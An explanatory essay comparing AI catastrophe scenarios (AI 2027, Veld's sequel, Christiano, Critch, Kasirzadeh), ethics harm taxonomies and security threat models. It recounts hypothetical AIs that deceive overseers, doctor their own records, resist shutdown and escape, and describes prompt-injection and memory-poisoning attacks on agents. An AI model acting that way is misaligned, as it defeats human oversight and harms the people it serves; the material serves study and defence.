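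The scenario has one leader because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the writers started in early 2024, Lifland recalled, and they assumed this would continue. By the time they were close to publishing, the race looked tighter, but they kept the single leader because changing it would have meant revising events throughout a long story. Lifland now thinks they could have predicted a close race if they had foreseen how widely computing power would be spread. None of the three innocent explanations for an omission quite covers this, because the writers knew about the pathway, had come to think it fairly likely, and weren't leaving it to anyone else.

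The assumption that an AI is a single agent with goals matters most in AI 2027 when Agent-4 turns against OpenBrain. The company's staff say "Agent-4 did this" when they mean all the copies together. A single copy doesn't mind being shut down, but the collective tries to preserve itself. AI 2027 compares it to human organisations, which tend to lose out to competitors if they don't try to preserve themselves. If the copies wanted different things, some might report the others, and the plot to build a loyal successor would be much harder to keep secret. Carlsmith expects AIs to seek power because power gives a system more options whatever its goal is, an argument known as instrumental convergence. Neither argument shows which goal an AI would have. Lifland said the team listed the possibilities and forced itself to choose one, which it gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

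The decisive period follows from the idea that AI will speed up AI research. To forecast each step, the writers of *AI 2027* estimated how long it would take human researchers alone and then divided by how much AI would speed them up. Lifland gave an example from memory:

3 years of human research ÷ 5 times the speed = 0.6 years

That is about seven months. As the systems improve, the divisor grows and the steps get shorter. Between March and December 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain goes from an AI that can do any coding job to one that far exceeds people at every mental task. Lifland puts the point of no return at the end of that year, although life remains comfortable for most people until 2030. On this timetable, a court case or an election could easily come too late to matter. The result is sensitive to both numbers, and Lifland called the estimate of human research time the weakest part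 of the method.

Institutions react in *AI 2027*. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. But the decision falls to a small committee whose members fear losing to China. The writers tested this assumption. According to Lifland, they tried for some time to write a hopeful ending with a much longer slowdown, but couldn't find geopolitical conditions for it that seemed realistic. Cotra expects companies to race because she thinks most AI researchers and executives don't believe the danger is great. The DeepMind reviewers were less convinced by the equivalent step in Christiano's second part, and asked why governments wouldn't require that people, not machines, make military decisions.

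The way writers construct a scenario can also leave out pathways. Lifland gave the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include it. But over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more such shocks, though critics would then have called each one far-fetched.

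### Pathways that insiders added

In 2021, Andrew Critch published the "production web", a story with no villain. Some type of job, such as management, becomes cheap to automate. Companies that automate it drive out those that don't, and the same then happens with engineering and other work. Soon the automated companies do much of their trade with each other. Goods are very cheap, but even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. By the time people realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Production gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

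Critch leaves out both the leading developer and the AI with a plan. Competition produces the same result whichever company automates first and whichever job is automated first, so the remedy must change the competition, and fixing one company's AI would achieve little. Commenters objected that the story no longer describes an existential risk if each AI reliably does what its owner wants. Critch replied that the central problem is a failure to cooperate on alignment, so cooperation and alignment both need solving. The DeepMind reviewers found the story plausible because society already has similar problems, for instance with fossil fuel companies. That comparison weakens the commenters' objection, since an oil company can do exactly what its owners want and still add to climate change. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell developed the idea in a 2023 taxonomy of risks to society.

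Jan Kulveit and colleagues also left out the decisive period in their 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. They argued that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can keep their names and procedures but lose their reasons to look after anyone. This can happen without any AI seeking power. The idea is close to the first part of Christiano's story, but Kulveit and colleagues focus more on why institutions served people.

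In 2025, Tom Davidson and colleagues described coups in which the AI may do exactly what it is told. Someone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI systems could replace them. The danger comes from systems that are loyal to one leader, openly or in secret, and from small groups that have the strongest AI to themselves. These coups show why it is faulty to assume that a catastrophe requires an AI with bad goals of its own. Making AI more obedient could even make a coup easier, unless there are also rules about whose orders it will follow. Scenario writers have taken up some of this concern. Lifland told Filan that having several competing companies would probably make extreme concentration of power less likely, because each could check the others.

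Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, starts from nearly the opposite assumptions to those of *AI 2027*. Power stays spread among many people and institutions, change stays slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has limitless ambitions. Bales then makes three claims. AI causes several separate harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. These harms make each other worse. And together they become bad enough to cause an existential catastrophe. The second claim is the distinctive one. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the harms that each would do alone, and H is the harm they do together, then:

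H > h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

Bales argues that H would be much larger than the sum, mainly because some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality can lead to unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid did to British hospitals at its peaks. Rich people who can pay to avoid problems have less reason to fix them, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problems are. Bales sees three routes from these harms to catastrophe: a few people or countries gain extreme power, people gradually lose control of society to AI systems, or an AI takes over. The AI takeover that other researchers write about becomes easier in a society already in crisis, so an AI could succeed with less ability and ambition.

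Bales deliberately leaves out how AI could help, and argues only that the model is plausible enough to deserve more study. Atoosa Kasirzadeh has developed a related model, which Bales calls complementary, and illustrated it with a speculative picture of 2040. It is encouraging that two researchers reached similar conclusions from different evidence. But neither the inequality nor the examples show how large the interactions would be, and Bales acknowledges that some interactions could reduce the harm, as when a dramatic accident might lead to better regulation.

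The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has a single leading company, but in the group's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind. A model from one of the rivals removes a safety check from hospital software, and four intensive-care patients die. Congress responds by funding safety research. The President later orders OpenBrain and its remaining rival to have their models test each other. The rival's model correctly concludes that OpenBrain's Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has doctored its own records and casts suspicion on its examiner, so the human experts find the results ambiguous.

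The President has Agent-4 shut down anyway, but by then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has allied itself with China's leading model. It then leaks itself online and offers its help to dozens of governments. Competition therefore gives people another way to check an AI, but it also gives the AI more places to escape to. Veld kept the dates of *AI 2027* so that readers could see what the changes did. But Veld also made Agent-4 resist being shut down, made alignment slightly easier and made the American government more competent, so it is hard to tell how much of the new plot is due to the rivals. The new scenario still has an AI with coherent goals and a decisive year.

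Safety researchers have named all of these pathways and given each a causal story, so none belongs in the most complete grade of omission. But many lack a test that could show the pathway starting. A company can check whether a model lies to its raters, but it is much less obvious how anyone would measure whether a production web was forming.

### Misuse and misalignment

Safety researchers usually sort catastrophic risks into misuse, where a person intends the harm, and misalignment, where the AI does. The DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes defending against misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them, through security, restricted access and monitoring. Its defence against misalignment is better training, with monitoring as a backup.

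Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, argued for abandoning the distinction. Richard Ngo, who did the underlying research at OpenAI, pointed out that misusing an AI agent will mostly consist of telling it to go and do something by itself. After that first instruction, its behaviour may look just like that of an agent that chose the task. Many of the technical problems also come in pairs:

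| When the worry is misalignment | When the worry is misuse |
|---|---|
| Monitoring what the AI does | Monitoring what users do with it |
| Finding an AI that behaves well until it sees a chance to act differently | Finding an AI that someone has secretly trained to change its behaviour when it sees a particular input |
| Stopping one AI from passing hidden messages to another | Stopping people from writing prompts that get round the AI's rules |

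Ngo also argues that using "misuse" for both terrorists and governments hides a difference that matters for policy. People who worry about terrorists making biological weapons tend to want limits on openly available AI models. But the worst biological weapons have probably come from governments, which will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes it. If governments are the main danger, open models might help, because defenders could use them. Ngo would rather talk about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately, whoever is in charge.

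Ngo's definition works well for coups, where an ambitious leader and an obedient AI are dangerous together, and for smaller cases such as the invented email leak, where a flaw in training and a hidden instruction both contributed. But some defences depend on the old distinction. For example, checking customers' identities can stop a terrorist but not a model with bad goals. The definition also still requires someone to be trying to grab power, so adopting it would merge two categories into one but still leave out the production web and gradual disempowerment.

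### Simple failures and long arguments

The failure stories in *AI 2027* and Carlsmith's report both depend on many things happening. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* warns that breaking a failure story into a series of claims can hide simpler dangers, and names Carlsmith's report as an example. The post ranks scenarios by how embarrassing it would be if humanity failed to prevent them. Some of these scenarios don't need an AI with a secret long-term plan. In one of the most embarrassing, a company releases a model without enough testing, and someone uses it to plan a catastrophic terrorist attack. In another, a model that imitates people very well imitates an angry one and launches cyberattacks.

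According to the post, analysts miss such cases because they consider the main actors' incentives and assume that nobody will make an obvious mistake. But when one mistake is enough, it has to be obvious to everyone who could make it. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 teams could each cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of avoiding it. The chance that all of them avoid it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a catastrophe is more likely than not, even though a failure by any one team would look absurd.

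The DeepMind reviewers found that Carlsmith's six claims help people see where they disagree. They also suspected that his method makes the final probability too low, because people hesitate to give any claim a probability close to 100%. Someone who gives 75% to each of six claims that deserve 90% will arrive at 18% instead of 53%.

Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, avoids the problem by treating most of the factors in the story as things that make the situation worse. Almost any of them could be removed and some risk would remain. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that refuting one step refutes the whole story, but it leaves open how much risk remains. Carlsmith's estimate of the remaining risk was the extra couple of percentage points for everything outside the six claims. That figure corresponds to the "all other problems" branch of the car mechanics' fault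 tree, which people tend to make too small.

### How far the narrow focus is deliberate

Some of these omissions are clearly choices. A reader of *What failure looks like* listed five scenarios that seemed to be missing, including AI propaganda that drives everyone effectively insane and AI-run companies that merge until one AI controls a country's economy. Christiano answered that two of the five would make the existing story worse without changing its outline. He said the other three were different problems, because the story was only about what happens if people fail to build AI that tries to do what they want. His risk estimates are just as narrow. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he says his 10% figure excludes most of what people normally worry about.

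The reader accepted the explanation but still worried that people would remember one vivid story as the main or only danger. Retelling can narrow a story further. Another commenter complained that Vox's version of Christiano's story seemed to leave out AI systems taking control by force. The DeepMind reviewers analysed a version of part one without power-seeking, although they thought Christiano had probably imagined some.

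The DeepMind team had a practical reason for its focus, since it judged each threat model by how well it would help the team choose research projects. When a critic argued that easy-to-measure goals were a likelier cause of disaster than a scheming AI, a member of the team replied that a good story needs details that are likely and that suggest a solution. If an AI in some sense knows that it is deceiving its designers, researchers can try to extract that knowledge. The same team member thought catastrophes from misalignment were about 20 times as likely to involve such deception as not. This was a personal guess, but it shows that the team had considered the other pathway and thought it less likely.

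The usual defence is that safety researchers concentrate on the worst outcomes. This justifies leaving out harms much smaller than a global catastrophe, but not the production web, gradual disempowerment or a permanent AI-backed dictatorship, which could all end about as badly as Agent-4's takeover. To justify leaving those out, researchers also have to argue that the solutions are political or economic and therefore someone else's job. Critch, Kulveit, Davidson and Bales have started working on such solutions.

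In *AI 2027*, people lose their jobs and one in ten Americans considers an AI a close friend, but these facts mainly explain the public mood while OpenBrain and the White House make the decisions. The four hospital deaths in Veld's scenario matter to the plot because they lead to new laws. If Bales is right that unemployment, inequality and distrust weaken a society's ability to respond to danger, even someone who cares only about preventing the worst outcome has a reason to study these smaller harms.

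## What do AI ethicists write about, and what do they leave out?

AI ethicists mostly write about systems that organisations already use, and about the people those systems harm. In a typical story, a company or public agency buys software to make decisions more cheaply. Many of the people affected are poor or belong to a group the institution already treated badly. The software may make mistakes or do exactly what its buyer wanted. Either way, someone loses a benefit, a job or a home, and can't find out why or get a human to reconsider. The AI in these stories doesn't have to be clever, and it usually has no goals of its own.

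### A fraud detector in Michigan

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) opens with Brian Russell, a father of two young children. His was one of more than 20,000 cases in which Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly flagged someone for unemployment benefit fraud. He had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

Other claimants sued, and a federal appeals court set out their account of how MiDAS worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The system took the wages that an employer had reported for a three-month quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in six weeks, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the other seven. MiDAS would calculate:

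$6,500 ÷ 13 weeks = $500 a week

She would then appear to have hidden $500 a week while claiming benefits. The system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer had reason to check. If she didn't answer within ten days, it could find her guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. Michigan could demand the benefits back plus a penalty of four times that amount, so $3,000 in benefits would become a debt of $15,000 before interest. The state could collect the money from her wages and tax refunds.

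Designers chose the averaging formula, officials chose to let the software decide alone, and legislators set the penalty. If a person had checked the software's decisions, the bad formula would mainly have created extra paperwork. Ethicists therefore tell the case as a story about an institution, and the remedies they suggest include appeals and compensation as well as better software.

The case also shows how broadly ethicists use the term "AI", since MiDAS applied rules that people had written. Raji and colleagues note that many of the supposedly intelligent systems public agencies use are simple models of this kind. A safety researcher could fairly say that we can learn little about advanced AI from MiDAS, but a more capable system would have done the same damage if the agency had given it the same powers and given claimants the same ten days.

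### Three ways to sort the harms

Ethicists have turned cases like this into risk taxonomies. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) listed 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from talking to human-like systems, and environmental and economic harms. A later conference version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), separated "observed" risks, which had evidence from existing language models, from "anticipated" ones. For example, there was evidence that GPT-3 completed analogies by linking "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases. The anticipated risks included personalised scams, help with writing malware, and people relying too much on human-like chatbots.

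In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 85 articles from a computing database and 125 more sources found through citations and organisations' websites. They dropped 38 of these and sorted the harms in the remaining 172 into five types.

| Type of harm | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces demeaning beliefs about a group | A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of Black women |
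| Allocative | A system withholds opportunities or resources | Advertisers use race to decide who sees housing adverts |
| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups | Speech recognition makes 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relationships or takes away someone's control | A man uses a car's app to track his former partner |
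| Social system | A system damages institutions, culture, the economy or the environment | Financial algorithms cause a "flash crash" |

Shelby and colleagues included "representational harm" and "allocative harm" in their search terms because those categories already dominated the field. A search like that tends to find more of what people have already named, so a gap in one list can carry over to the next. They warn that their taxonomy could hinder users' imagination, and that it reflects mainly Western academic work and leaves out community campaigns. Their method still left room for other harms, since they developed the last two types in the table during the sorting.

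Raji and colleagues sorted cases by why the system failed. From a database of more than 800 incidents, they kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. Some systems attempted impossible tasks, such as identifying criminals from their faces. Others had engineering faults, broke down in real use, or never had the abilities their sellers claimed. New York's transit authority went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

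The paper's criticism extends to other ethicists. A researcher who asks how to balance a hiring tool's accuracy against its fairness has already assumed that the tool is accurate. A product that doesn't work has much less benefit to weigh against its harms. Safety researchers have also taken up this idea. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces a taxonomy of these failures in its chapter on malfunctions.

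Some ethics taxonomies come from inside the industry. Weidinger and colleagues all worked at DeepMind, and eight of the eleven people who wrote the Shelby taxonomy worked at Google. The DeepMind lists cover harms from operating language models but exclude most harms from making them, such as poor working conditions for the people who label training data. An AI company would bear much of the blame for those harms, so the exclusion fits the prediction that communities leave out harms of their own making. But Weidinger and colleagues state the exclusion and direct readers to research on the subject, so they may have left those harms out only to keep a long report manageable.

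### Evidence first, and someone to hold responsible

Ethicists generally want evidence of a harm before they give it priority. Shelby and colleagues even define harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's use. One practical reason is that a company or government will dispute an accusation, but a measured failure is hard to deny, as Raji and colleagues point out. There is also a moral reason, since a person who has lost her home has a claim to help now.

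Ethicists also distrust predictions that rely on AI sellers' claims. Raji and colleagues borrow the term "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power in order to warn about it. The personality scores produced by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica were barely better than chance, though many people had feared it could use them to manipulate voters.

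Ethicists also assume that people and institutions are responsible for what AI does. A court can order a state agency to repay a claimant, but it can't usefully punish an algorithm. This makes many of them wary of describing AI as an agent, even when the description is accurate. If a Michigan official had said "the computer decided", the statement would have been true but also an excuse. Weidinger and colleagues warn that when people treat a chatbot as human-like, responsibility can shift from its developers to the chatbot. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that organisations may obscure the human decisions behind their systems by overstating how independent those systems are.

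However, people can be responsible even when an AI acts in ways nobody chose. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite she neither wanted nor ordered, and an AI company could be responsible in the same way for an agent that ignores its instructions. To work out what the company should have done, investigators would need to describe what the agent was doing and why. An ethicist who avoids that description to keep attention on the company could weaken the case against it.

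### Rapid progress and AI that acts alone

The usual complaint about AI ethicists is that they ignore how fast AI is improving and what it might do without being told, and their taxonomies largely support this. The 2021 DeepMind report deliberately excludes risks that depend on capabilities several years away or on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The report states these exclusions and refers readers to the safety literature, and its team included Geoffrey Irving and Zac Kenton, who both work on AI safety.

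That decision made sense in 2021 but makes less sense now. Weidinger and colleagues called their report a snapshot and expected to have missed risks that would take time to appear. The problem was worse for Shelby and colleagues. They began collecting papers in February 2022 and finished coding them in July, before ChatGPT came out, but didn't present the taxonomy until August 2023. A review like this can include a harm only after it has happened, researchers have studied it, and a journal or conference has published the study. That worked tolerably well for benefit systems that stayed in use for years, but AI companies now release new models every few months.

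Raji and colleagues went further and called the worry that people could lose control of an intelligent agent "extremely premature", because it assumed that the industry could already build AI that achieves any goal its designers state clearly. In 2022, this was a reasonable conclusion to draw from failed benefit systems. It is no longer a good reason to dismiss the worry, since AI agents now complete long software and research tasks with little supervision.

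The argument also missed one of the main safety stories, goal misgeneralisation, in which the designers fail to give a competent AI the goal they want. The objection works better against the older paperclip story, in which the AI does exactly what its designers asked. Raji and colleagues are still right that AI can fail in dull ways and that companies oversell it. Neither problem goes away when the best models improve.

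These taxonomies at most partly omit AI that acts on its own, since ethicists have named it but haven't explained how it happens. Ethicists can reasonably say that safety researchers are handling it, but this division of work could leave some questions unaddressed. Safety researchers tend to ask how to stop an agent from misbehaving, while ethicists ask how a person can challenge an institution's decision. Someone harmed by an agent that nobody instructed needs answers to both questions.

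At a Stanford workshop for the two groups, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell suggested a way to connect them. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, he showed that the safety concern about AI pursuing an imperfect measure of success is also a reason to give more people a say in AI. If only a few people choose the measure, it is more likely to leave out something that matters to everyone else.

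### A catastrophe made of ordinary harms

Some researchers have argued that the harms ethicists list could themselves lead to catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) proposed in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that existing AI could make other existential risks worse, even if nobody builds a misaligned superintelligence. Kasirzadeh (2024) turned a similar idea into a full failure story in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*.

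Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses. In the decisive one, a superintelligent system causes an existential catastrophe in a single sudden event. In the accumulative one, smaller disruptions gradually make society less resilient, until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society can absorb a shock of size 10, and that disinformation, unemployment and distrust reduce that capacity by 1 each year. In the first year, the society recovers from a blackout of size 4. After seven years, it can absorb only 3, and the same blackout makes it collapse. Someone who studied only the blackout would misjudge the danger, which also depends on how much the society has already weakened. Real harms would also worsen one another, so the decline could speed up.

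Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and the world economy has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets. People riot, and governments can't restore order because people no longer trust what they see or hear. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

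One obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more interconnected, citing Covid as an example of how quickly a local problem can spread. This explains how a collapse could become global. But to be an existential catastrophe, the collapse would also have to leave survivors unable ever to rebuild, and the reply doesn't explain why it would. Most economies recovered from Covid, which is evidence against a permanent collapse. A second objection is that nobody could track so many small harms. Kasirzadeh argues that this is a reason to build better monitoring, with regulators in different sectors sharing data, and calls for computer simulations to test the idea.

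Kasirzadeh also says there is no inherent reason to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be true, but it doesn't show how likely either is. People also have few successes in the story. Basic income fails, new jobs don't appear, and AI seems to help attackers more than defenders.

Given what AI agents can do in 2026, the biggest gap in Kasirzadeh's story is at the turning point. The story never identifies who attacks the power grids. It includes networks of hijacked devices that can act with some independence, but no AI with its own aims that might exploit a weakened society. Bales includes that route in the polycrisis model. Kasirzadeh's story also unfolds over about 15 years. If AI speeds up its own development, much more capable systems could arrive while the ordinary harms are still building up, and regulators would face both at once.

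### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also take everyday harms seriously, but they reject the superintelligence framing. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, helped write a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but people could still control.

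Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the difference between inventing a technology and using it. Narayanan's slides on the essay list four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, a few people adopt them, and then everyone else adapts. A language model belongs to the first stage and an AI code editor to the second. A higher test score shows progress only at the first stage, because hospitals and courts still have to change their rules, retrain staff and find out whether the product helps. They also expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, which would give people time to notice problems.

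*AI as Normal Technology* discusses accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and recommends resilience (the ability to limit damage and recover from it) as the main defence against catastrophe. But it deliberately stops short of superintelligence. In a passage that the law review site Jotwell quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, for whom "it would have been futile to try to predict electricity or computers". They reject a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves extremely quickly, so they see no need to look further ahead. If superintelligence arrives, they expect people to be better placed by then to prepare for what follows.

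This is a considered judgement, but it depends on the claim that there won't be a fast takeoff. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make AI normal. The internet can't plan, and slow adoption doesn't make a system that can plan any easier to control.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is weakest on AI companies' use of their own models. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new tool, but a company that uses its own AI for research can adopt a new model the day it finishes training. *AI 2027* sets the dangerous part of its story inside such a company. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the results would still spread slowly through the economy, but an AI could escape from the company or sabotage its research before other industries adopted it.

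*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, points out that people can hold worldviews that contradict each other's but seem obvious to those who hold them. It gives little weight to readers coming round to its view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, since one product is poor evidence about AI's long-term path. By the same standard, one impressive model doesn't refute the view. Rapid progress across many areas is better evidence against it, but that progress counts more against slow invention than against slow adoption, and the view depends only on slow adoption.

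### Do catastrophe stories distract people from present harms?

Many ethicists think catastrophe stories do harm because they attract a lot of attention and money, both of which are limited, and so leave less for people whom AI is already harming. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a June 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was posing risks today. Some critics add that AI companies benefit from the stories, which make their products sound powerful and draw attention away from the harm those products do now.

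*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and questions each one. Investment in AI did rise at the same time as talk of extinction, but ChatGPT could have caused both. Even if the talk did bring in money, that wouldn't necessarily take anything away from work on present harms. The paper finds it more convincing that technology executives could well distract from current harms by opposing regulation and offering to regulate themselves, but they could do that without mentioning extinction.

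Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the argument about public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, two with Americans only and one with Americans and Britons. Each participant read either five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings.

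| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the stories distracted people, the last three rows should be negative. Only one figure is, from Study 2, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The result didn't recur in the larger Study 3. The reported figures imply that the true change in Study 3 was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4, which would rule out a fall as large as the one in Study 2. However, each participant in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while everyone in Study 3 rated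 all the statements. Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about biased software or lost jobs, but it doesn't show what years of such coverage would do. Hoes and Gilardi also measured public concern, not research effort or spending. Participants didn't have to choose between risks and could rate both 9 out of 10. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said the debate shouldn't be "either-or". That is sensible advice to the public, but it is harder to follow for a funder with only one grant left.

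Other research also suggests that talk of extinction doesn't easily distract the public from other AI harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages were about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. If people don't pay much attention to extinction, it can't draw much of their attention away from other issues.

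Ethicists who make the distraction argument often worry more about institutions. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues (2024) argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk came up in the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned policymakers not to let them distract from nearer problems.

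Funding records would be better evidence, though people could easily misread them. Suppose ethics receives $60 million of the $100 million spent on research into AI's harms. Catastrophe stories then attract new donors, the total doubles, and ethics gets $80 million. Its share has fallen from 60% to 40%, but it has $20 million more to spend. The stories would be a distraction if ethics had less money than it would have had without them, for instance because a funder cancelled a study of benefit systems to pay for one on superintelligence.

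## What do security experts write about, and what do they leave out?

Most security experts' failure stories are about an attacker who wants something the owner of an AI system doesn't want them to have, such as customer records, free computing power or a copy of the model. The attacker finds a way in and gets the system to break one of its owner's rules. Since 2025, more of these stories have been about AI agents, which an attacker may trick into sending files or moving money, rather than just giving a bad answer as a chatbot would.

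### A threat model for the email agent

A security expert usually builds a threat model by listing the assets worth protecting, the attackers and their abilities, the points of entry, and the defences. Suppose the energy supplier had hired an expert to do this before it put an AI agent in charge of customer email.

The assets would include the customer records, the agent's passwords and the supplier's reputation, since the agent can write to anyone on the supplier's behalf. There are many possible attackers. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) counts five parties that could each make an AI system misbehave: the company that provides the model, the sources of its training data, its users, and the outside data and outside systems it relies on. The expert then matches each attacker to the ways they could get in and the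 defences against them.

| Attacker | Point of entry | What could happen | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger who can send email | A message or attachment | The agent obeys instructions hidden in the text and sends out records | Let the agent open only the record of the customer it is answering |
| A customer with an account | The agent's memory | A false note changes how the agent answers other people | Keep each customer's notes separate |
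| The maker of an add-on tool | The tool's replies | The agent treats a reply as an order | Approve tools in advance and check their output |
| Someone at the AI company | The model itself | The model behaves well in tests and badly in use | Log what the agent does and keep a way to switch it off |

Security experts call the stranger's trick a confused deputy attack. The stranger isn't allowed to see the records, but the agent is, and the stranger gets the agent to use its access for them. Language models are easy to confuse in this way because they receive their instructions and the text they are working on as a single stream. Experts call the general problem prompt injection, and Rescorla writes that nobody knows a robust defence. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of risks for language models, told the security company ReversingLabs that experts had first compared it with SQL injection,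 a database attack that careful programmers can mostly prevent. They now expect some prompt injections to succeed even when programmers are careful.

This changes which defences are worth adopting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 hostile emails arrive each year and each has a 5% chance of fooling the agent. A filter that stops nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise succeed lowers this to 0.5%. But the chance that at least one succeeds during the year is still about 78% (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). If the agent can open only one record at a time, each success exposes one customer instead of 4,000.

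So with this method, the expert finds the hidden instruction and a good remedy. But the expert would have nowhere to record several other problems, because they have no attacker. The agent might misunderstand a request to close an old account and close the new one. The supplier might tell the agent to chase tenants for unpaid bills, and it might do so relentlessly. Customers who can't reach a human might give up on complaints they would have won. The expert could write "the agent" in the "attacker" column, but would then have to explain what the agent wants, which safety researchers also find difficult.

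The Threat Modeling Manifesto's question about how a system could fail is broad enough to cover all of these, but security experts often narrow it. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against AI agents, adopts the manifesto's four questions but describes threat modelling as analysing a system "from an adversarial perspective".

### The main catalogues

Few experts start with an empty table. They take likely attacks from public catalogues, which have changed quickly as agents have spread.

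The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and the current edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). According to the OECD's page on the taxonomy, it covers the stages of a system's life at which attacks happen, along with attackers' goals, abilities and knowledge. For example, someone who plants misleading web pages for a model to learn from attacks during training and may know nothing about how the model works. Someone who alters a photograph so that a finished model misreads it attacks later, and a copy of the model would help. Finadium's *NIST finalizes guidelines for adversarial attacks on AI systems* reports that the 2025 edition restructured the section on generative AI.

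ATLAS is more of a working reference. It comes from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government and also runs ATT&CK, an older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS divides an attack into tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (ways to achieve them). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies as of that September. Most of the techniques added that month, such as planting false information in an agent's memory, involved agents.

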